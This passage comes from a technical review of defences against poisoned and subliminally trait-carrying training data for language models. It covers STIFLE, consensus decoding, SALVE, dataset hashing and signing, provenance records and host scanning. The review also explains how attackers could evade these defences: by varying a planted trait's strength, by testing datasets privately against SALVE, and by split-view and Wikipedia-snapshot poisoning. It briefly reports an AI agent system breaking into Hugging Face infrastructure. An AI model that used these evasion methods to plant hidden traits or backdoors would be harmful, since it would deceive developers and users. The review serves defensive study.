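$$\bar\Delta = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \Delta_j, \qquad S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\Delta_j - \bar\Delta)(\Delta_j - \bar\Delta)^\top.$$

The scatter matrix records how much the updates vary in each direction. STIFLE's estimate of the trait direction is

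$$\hat u = \frac{S^{-1}\bar\Delta}{\lVert S^{-1}\bar\Delta \rVert}.$$

The inverse $S^{-1}$ divides the mean in each direction by its variance, which shrinks whatever the datasets disagree about.

A case with only two directions, one for the trait and one for a useful capability, shows the effect. The two are at right angles and vary independently. The trait has a mean of 1 across the datasets and a variance of 0.01. The capability has a mean of 3 and a variance of 4, because some datasets exercise it far more than others. The mean update therefore points mostly at the capability. Dividing by the variances gives

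$$\frac{1}{0.01} = 100 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{3}{4} = 0.75,$$

so the estimate points almost entirely at the trait.

Egan and colleagues prove a general version of this. They define a direction's inconsistency $\rho$ as its variance divided by the square of its mean, which is 0.01 for the trait in the example and about 0.44 for the capability. If $\rho_{\text{trait}}$ is the most inconsistent the trait can be and $\rho_{\text{cap}}$ the least inconsistent any capability can be, then

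$$\text{share of } \hat u \text{ pointing away from the trait} \le \left(\frac{\rho_{\text{trait}}}{\rho_{\text{cap}}}\right)^2 + \text{a small error}.$$

The share refers to squared length. In the example, the bound is about 0.05%, and the true figure is about 0.006%.

The theorem assumes that every dataset pushes the model towards the trait, and more evenly than towards any shared capability. It also assumes that the trait's strength is uncorrelated with that of any capability, and that task-specific changes roughly cancel out in the average. It covers only cases in which the capability is at least as strong as the trait in the mean update. If the trait is much stronger, averaging the updates is enough to recover it.

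Applying this to real models is difficult. The experiments used nine updates at a time, each with about 20 million numbers, so $S$ has no ordinary inverse. The team adds a small constant to make the calculation possible, and an algebraic shortcut reduces it to a nine-by-nine problem. But nine vectors in such a large space almost always have exactly equal components along some direction, whether or not the teacher has a trait, so perfect consistency is not evidence of one. Egan and colleagues say that their estimator always returns some direction and describe it as a screening procedure, so the developer still has to find out what the direction does to a model.

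*Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) gives some independent support for rescaling. The researchers knew the teacher's steering vector, so they could check how well training recovered it. A similar correction, which rescales directions using Fisher information, brought the recovered vector substantially closer to the true one.

### Removing the trait and bringing it out

Egan and colleagues tested STIFLE on nine animal preferences and ten tasks. Six of the tasks were to continue lists of numbers, colours, first names, chemical elements, musical instruments or minerals. The others were code, maths reasoning, common-sense reasoning and news summaries. The team filtered out references to the animal, including unexpected ones such as Lionel and Leo, which the teacher model with the lion preference tended to add to lists of names.

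For each task, they calculated the trait direction from the other nine. They then removed some of that direction from the held-out task's update:

$$\theta(\alpha) = \theta_{\text{base}} + \Delta - \alpha(\Delta \cdot \hat u)\hat u.$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the update is unchanged, and at $\alpha = 1$ it has no component along $\hat u$. The main results cover preferences for owls and butterflies on five tasks. In every case, some $\alpha \le 1$ removed the preference while the student kept its performance on the task. Since the direction came from other tasks, it can't have been a quirk of the update the team was correcting.

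For the list tasks, the team measured performance as the share of answers that follow the required format, which is less demanding than the word "performance" suggests. They used accuracy for the two reasoning tasks and overlap with existing summaries for the news, but didn't measure performance on code. A developer also needs to know the trait to choose $\alpha$, because the recommended procedure is to lower $\alpha$ step by step and keep the smallest value at which a test for the trait still finds nothing.

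To discover the trait, the team used much larger values of $\alpha$. Between 1 and about 5, the animal preference returned and task performance fell sharply. Between about 5 and 8, students mentioned the animal when answering unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France. Above about 8, they produced nonsense. A developer could therefore look for a hidden trait by raising $\alpha$ until the model starts bringing up something odd.

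In that range, the students also named the animal when asked which animal they disliked, so the method may reveal the subject of a hidden preference without showing whether the model is for or against it. The main experiments also don't test STIFLE on datasets from a neutral teacher, so it is unclear how often a developer would see an odd topic in data with no hidden trait.

All the students were Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion parameters, trained with small LoRA add-ons. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) found that hidden traits can transfer strongly with LoRA but typically don't transfer when developers train all the parameters. STIFLE's tests therefore cover the kind of training in which the problem is most common, but they don't show whether STIFLE works when training all the parameters does pass on a trait.

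### Agreement between independent sources

Consensus decoding prevents unwanted behaviour without identifying it. In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) assume that a developer has several datasets for the same task from different sources. If the sources are independent, all the datasets should teach the task, but each may have its own hidden fault.

The developer fine-tunes a separate copy of the base model on each dataset. The copies then write new answers to all the prompts together, one token at a time, and the developer trains a fresh student on those answers. In the simplest version, each token's score is the lowest probability that any copy gives it:

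$$\text{score}(v) = \min_i \pi_i(v).$$

Suppose the base model gives "rosemary" a 5% chance of being the next word in a recipe. Fine-tuning on the rosemary seller's dataset raises this to 30%, while fine-tuning on another publisher's recipes leaves it at 5%. Averaging the two would give 17.5%, so some of the seller's influence would remain. Taking the minimum gives 5%, before rescaling to make the scores add up to 100%. A second version changes the base model's probability only if all the fine-tuned copies moved it in the same direction, and then uses the smallest of their changes.

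In the subliminal test, both datasets taught the model to end answers with a joke, but one also carried a preference for pandas and the other a preference for eagles. The student ended 86.17% of its answers with a joke, and its preference for the two animals was only 0.55 percentage points above the base model's. In another test, up to three of the four copies had learned to give unsafe medical advice. The student gave such advice in at most 5% of answers and still performed well on the useful task of classifying users' requests.

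Requiring every copy to agree can also discard a useful skill that one source failed to teach. When one of four datasets lacked the jokes, the minimum rule removed them entirely. Requiring only three copies to agree brought them back in 104 of 128 answers. But the relaxed rule also let through unsafe medical advice in 36 of 80 answers when three sources taught it.

The method therefore works only if more sources teach the skill than teach any one fault. An attacker who publishes under several names could break that condition. Narang and colleagues built the datasets themselves, and some of their medical copies differed only in the random numbers used in training. The experiments therefore don't show that datasets from real publishers would be different enough for the method to work.

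Consensus decoding keeps what the datasets share, whereas STIFLE treats what they share most evenly as a possible hidden trait. Consensus decoding would therefore preserve a poisoned teacher's preference if that teacher had secretly written all the datasets. If unrelated teachers wrote them, STIFLE would have no common trait to find and might remove something useful. A developer has to know where the datasets came from to choose between the methods.

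### Cost and access

| Defence | What the developer needs | Main work | Does it identify the trait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking divergence tokens | The trait and a model that can act as the teacher | Comparing different preferences on every example | No |
| Removing the teacher's steering vector | The trait prompt and control of the teacher | Generating the data again | No |
| SALVE | One dataset and a model with open parameters | About 1.5 GPU-hours per run on number lists | Often, in words |
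| STIFLE | Varied datasets from one teacher and a model with open parameters | One fine-tuning run per dataset | Sometimes, by amplifying the change |
| Consensus decoding | Datasets from independent sources | One fine-tuning run per source, new answers to every prompt, and a final student | No |

SALVE is the most practical choice for a developer who has downloaded a single dataset. It needs no clean copy for comparison, and the developer can use it before training a student model. Even a garbled result may suggest subjects to check in a later model audit.

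STIFLE suits a company that trains on several kinds of data from its own earlier model. Such a company would already have the datasets and is also the kind of developer most likely to pass on a fault by accident. Consensus decoding takes the most work, but its decoding step doesn't need access to a model's parameters. Narang and colleagues tried that step through the commercial interfaces of GPT-3.5 and Kimi K2.6, using prompts to create the different preferences. The step reduced the excess animal preference, which had ranged from 34% to 75%, to 2.3% or less.

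### Phantom Transfer, backdoors and adapting attackers

Neither SALVE nor STIFLE has results for Phantom Transfer, for backdoors with a trigger, or for an attacker who knows about the defence.

Phantom Transfer would be a hard test for SALVE because its teachers had to be brief as well as love a target. Brevity affects every answer much more visibly than the love does, so a search for the best-fitting prompt might find only the brevity. Hu and colleagues warn that a single prompt may capture just the most obvious effects of a dataset. A developer could start with an instruction to be brief in the prompt, then search for what else explains the data. The success with preference data on unrelated models gives some hope that this could work even when the teacher is a closed model such as GPT-4.1. For now, the text-embedding method in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*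 is much simpler, and there is direct evidence for it on these datasets.

STIFLE would first need more than one dataset. A developer could split a Phantom Transfer dataset by subject, but every part would teach brevity about as consistently as the preference. The theorem assumes that no useful capability is that consistent, so the estimate might recover brevity instead of the preference.

A system prompt can describe a backdoor, for example by telling a model to recommend rosemary when someone mentions a copper pan. But SALVE scores its candidates on only 256 examples. If 1% of the dataset contained the trigger, about two or three of those examples would include it, too few to change the average loss much. Egan and colleagues leave backdoors to future work.

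They discuss traits that transfer unevenly, which STIFLE might miss, but argue that missing them is mostly harmless because a student would not reliably acquire them. That seems reasonable for accidental traits but not for planted ones, because an attacker can vary a trait's strength while keeping it strong everywhere. Suppose the trait in the two-direction example had a strength of 1 in half the datasets and 3 in the other half. It would never be weaker than its previous average, but its mean would be 2 and its variance 1, so its weight would fall from 100 to 2. The capability direction would then account for about 12% of the estimate's squared length.

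An attacker could also run SALVE privately on several versions of a dataset and publish one that produced a harmless-looking prompt. Each run takes about 1.5 GPU-hours, so this would require little compute. The prompts recovered from preference data varied between models, so the developer could run the search on a different model, but an attacker could check other models too.

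## Tracing and verifying where a dataset came from

An attacker can keep revising a poisoned dataset until content filters and even searches such as SALVE find nothing wrong with it. Other defences instead check who released the data, how they made it, and whether anyone has changed it since.

### Links that change after review

Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, because the publisher can't afford to store the images or has no right to copy them. Each developer downloads the images separately, sometimes years after the list was published. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker could buy domains that had expired in the meantime and put new content at the old addresses. The paper calls this split-view poisoning, because a reviewer who checked the dataset at its release and a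 developer who downloads it later see different images.

For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the LAION-400M dataset, or about 41,000 images. To find out whether people still downloaded such datasets, the team bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also trained an image model on a private copy of LAION-400M in which they had replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total. In 60% of attempts, the model gave the targeted image the wrong label the team had chosen.

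They searched two of the datasets for signs that someone had already done this and found none. The only domain that matched the pattern belonged to a speculator who served advertisements.

The team's remedy was a cryptographic hash, a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single character produces a different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one. The publisher calculates $h = H(x)$ for each item $x$ and includes it in the list. The developer downloads whatever is now at the address, $x'$, and keeps it only if

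$$H(x') = h.$$

This check also discards images that have changed harmlessly, because a website that resizes a picture changes its hash. Of the 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million had the same hash. The check would throw away 62% of the surviving images, presumably almost all of them harmless. A perceptual hash, which tolerates small changes to an image, would keep more of them, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to pass it.

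Hashes also don't detect poison that was already present when the publisher made the list, such as the planted comments that Graf and colleagues studied. Wikipedia's official snapshots, which developers usually train on, have a related weakness. The program that made them copied articles in a predictable order when Carlini and colleagues studied them in 2022. An attacker could estimate when it would reach an article, usually to within about half an hour, and edit the article just beforehand. The snapshot would keep the edit even if editors soon reverted it.

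The team estimated that this could poison 6.5% of English articles, though edit limits and account blocks would probably keep a real attacker below that. They suggested holding each snapshot back for a day and applying trusted editors' corrections before release. By their figures, a day is long enough for editors to revert about 90% of bad edits, compared with 50% in five minutes.

Publishers have responded unevenly to split-view poisoning. The paper reports that six datasets added hashes of their images and the team added an optional check to the most popular download program. For three of these datasets, however, a note elsewhere in the paper mentions only hashes of the address and caption, which wouldn't protect the image. Three large datasets released after the paper first appeared had no hashes. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) describes a dataset that stores copies of its images, which is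 a more thorough solution.

Synthetic text largely avoids the problem, since its author can upload the actual files. But the author can replace those files after people have reviewed them, so a developer still needs to record the exact version and its hash.

### Signed datasets and models

A published hash helps only if the developer gets it from somewhere the attacker can't alter, because someone who breaks into a host and replaces a dataset could also replace the hash beside it. A digital signature solves this. The author signs the hashes with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An intruder without the secret key can't sign the altered files in the author's name.

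*Sentry* (2025) builds on Sigstore to authenticate datasets and models. Sigstore is a signing system that verifies a signer's identity through a login and records the signature in a public log. Carlini and colleagues had earlier proposed public records for datasets because they would make it hard for a publisher to give different people different versions unnoticed.

Signing is more developed for models than for datasets. In April 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a tool that signs models of any size and format. Google (2025) named dataset signing as a future goal, and SciPy's *From Model to Trust* (2025) describes a conference talk that extended the method to datasets.

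NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. But a signature only helps if someone checks it, and *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found that enforcing the check when a server downloads a model was still manual.

The signature also has to cover the whole release. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works through the unsigned templates and settings around a signed model. Signing and checking everything would prevent it, but the paper notes that people who share models on open hubs rarely do so. A dataset's author would likewise need to sign any loading script and prompt template along with the examples.

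### Recording which model wrote each example

Tracing how the author made the data requires a provenance record, because a signature doesn't cover this. For a synthetic dataset, a useful record would list each example's teacher model and exact version, its system prompt, the source of its question, and any later filtering or rewording.

Several defences against hidden traits depend on this information, including Cho and colleagues' screen for stereotypes and the choice between STIFLE and consensus decoding. If a teacher later turns out to be faulty, developers can also use the record to find and remove all of that teacher's output.

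Standard formats exist for parts of such a record. CycloneDX, a format for listing software components, has a machine-learning version that covers models and datasets. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) lists it as the standard ECMA-424. The paper also cites a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, for cryptographic records that run from training data to a model's output.

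Any such record has a weakness in that the author writes it. A developer may be able to test part of it, but only if the teacher is an open model. Hu and colleagues proved that no system prompt fits unfiltered data better than the teacher's own. If a search found a prompt that fitted clearly better than the recorded one, the record would probably be wrong or incomplete. The test would be less reliable on filtered data.

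### From the rosemary seller to a developer

Suppose the rosemary seller tells an open model to love rosemary and has it answer 20,000 cooking questions. The seller hashes the files, signs the hashes, and uploads everything with a record that names the model but leaves out the system prompt. The host scans the files. A developer downloads them, checks the hashes and the signature, and keeps a signed record of every later change. Nothing fails:

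| Check | What passing it proves | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The developer has the files that the seller hashed | Whether the seller had already poisoned them |
| Signature | Someone with the seller's key or login approved the files | Whether that person is honest |
| Public log | The signature is on the public record | Whether anyone has examined the data |
| Host's malware scan | The scanner recognised no malicious code | What the answers will teach a model |
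| Teacher record | The seller claims that this model wrote the answers | Whether the claim is true and complete |
| Developer's own record | What the developer changed after the download | What happened before it |

These checks would have stopped a stranger who broke into the host and added rosemary to an honest cook's dataset, because the hashes would no longer have matched and the stranger couldn't have signed new ones as the cook. But the seller released exactly the files they meant to release. Carlini and colleagues state that their defences assume an honest publisher, but in Hollinsworth's attack the publisher is the attacker.

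An honest author could also sign a poisoned dataset without knowing it, because the teacher had a fault that nobody had noticed.

The signature becomes more useful once someone discovers the poison, because developers can then look for everything else released under the same identity and stop using it. This won't deter a seller who can open another account.

### What Hugging Face scans for

According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the site scans every file for malware each time someone uploads a change. Its documentation also lists scans for leaked passwords and keys, and for unsafe pickle files, which can run code when opened. Two security companies, JFrog and Protect AI, supply further scanners. JFrog's analyses code inside model files, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on JFrog, and Hugging Face describes Protect AI's as catching pickle, Keras and other exploits.

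Since October 2025, the site has also shown results from VirusTotal, a malware-checking service, for datasets as well as models. VirusTotal (2025) mentions data poisoning as a threat to AI, but the tools it describes look for dangerous code. None of these descriptions includes a scan for poisoned text, so a clean result is not evidence that a dataset or model is free of hidden preferences or backdoors.

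Scanning datasets for code is still worthwhile. In July 2026, an AI agent system broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure, starting with a malicious dataset that ran code while the site was processing it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, but the break-in shows why developers shouldn't have to rely on the host alone to confirm that a file is unchanged. When *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) examined the site, Hugging Face didn't expose its users' public keys, so the researchers had to trust the site's own labels for which signatures were valid.

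*Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) describes a search of every public dataset on Hugging Face, which found 221,303 working credentials in 6,003 datasets. The collection is therefore not too large to scan for poison, but a poisoned answer, such as one that recommends rosemary, has no distinctive mark to search for. A password or key often has a recognisable form, and a program can test whether it works.

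### Official advice and legal duties

The most detailed official guidance is *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency, two other US agencies and counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It advises organisations to digitally sign the original data, have each person who changes them sign the new version, and log every change in a record that nobody can alter undetected. Publishers of link-based datasets should include hashes of the linked content, and developers should discard any content that doesn't match its hash. If the stored data fail their certificate check before a training run, the developer should stop the run and investigate.

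The agencies also suggest that developers require suppliers to formally certify that a dataset or model is free from known compromised data. Certification does little against poison that nobody has found. Even a supplier who trained a test model on the dataset could miss data that are harmless until someone mixes them with clean examples.

For web crawls, which have no reviewed original to hash, the guidance repeats a suggestion by Carlini and colleagues to trust an item only if it appears on many websites. This works only if the sites are independent, unlike those of the Pravda network. The agencies advise organisations that can't examine a web crawl properly to avoid using one for now.

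Later findings cast doubt on the guidance's advice to outnumber a small number of poisoned examples with clean data so that the model "forgets" them. Extra clean data made little difference to the gibberish backdoor that Souly and colleagues studied, and it helped create the backdoors in Clarke and colleagues' work.

Professional guidance is similar but shorter. In *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of common software risks, recommends tracking where data came from with a tool such as CycloneDX, vetting suppliers, and using version control to spot changes. RAND's *Data Provenance* advises using hashes and signatures and checking data against several sources. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026), an industry guide, sets out maturity levels for adopting model signing.

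All of this is voluntary, including the use of standard formats such as ECMA-424. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and its rules for high-risk systems, which don't yet apply, call for measures against data poisoning where appropriate. Neither provision requires dataset publishers to sign their datasets or name the model that generated them.

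### Data with mixed or unknown authors

Cloud and colleagues argue in *Nature* that safety evaluations may need to examine where models and data came from as well as how a model behaves. As quoted in Live Science, they reason that a model that becomes misaligned at any point in its development might pass the fault to later models through the data it writes, even if developers remove every overt sign of it. If neither the data nor ordinary tests reveal the fault, the data's history may be the only sign of a problem.

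In practice, much of this history is missing. Web pages rarely indicate whether a person or a model wrote them, and people copy datasets into other datasets without saying so. *DIPBox* (2026) compared brain-tumour image datasets on Hugging Face, including some whose descriptions mentioned no earlier source, and found identical images in different datasets. The upload dates suggested, but couldn't prove, that one dataset might be partly a copy of another. The sample was small and limited to medical images, but text is at least as easy to copy.

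When a dataset's history is missing, a developer can still be cautious, for instance by giving the data a smaller share of the training mix or testing the finished model more heavily. Companies that train on their own models' output have no excuse for missing history, since they can record the teacher model and prompt as they generate each example. This record would help them trace the kind of accident that worried Hollinsworth.

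Even a complete history of every example may not reveal an attack. An attacker using Logit-Linear Selection picks examples that do come from the named source, so the record would also have to show who chose them and how. Knowing which models wrote the answers in Olmo 3's preference data helped Blank and colleagues explain the sycophancy.
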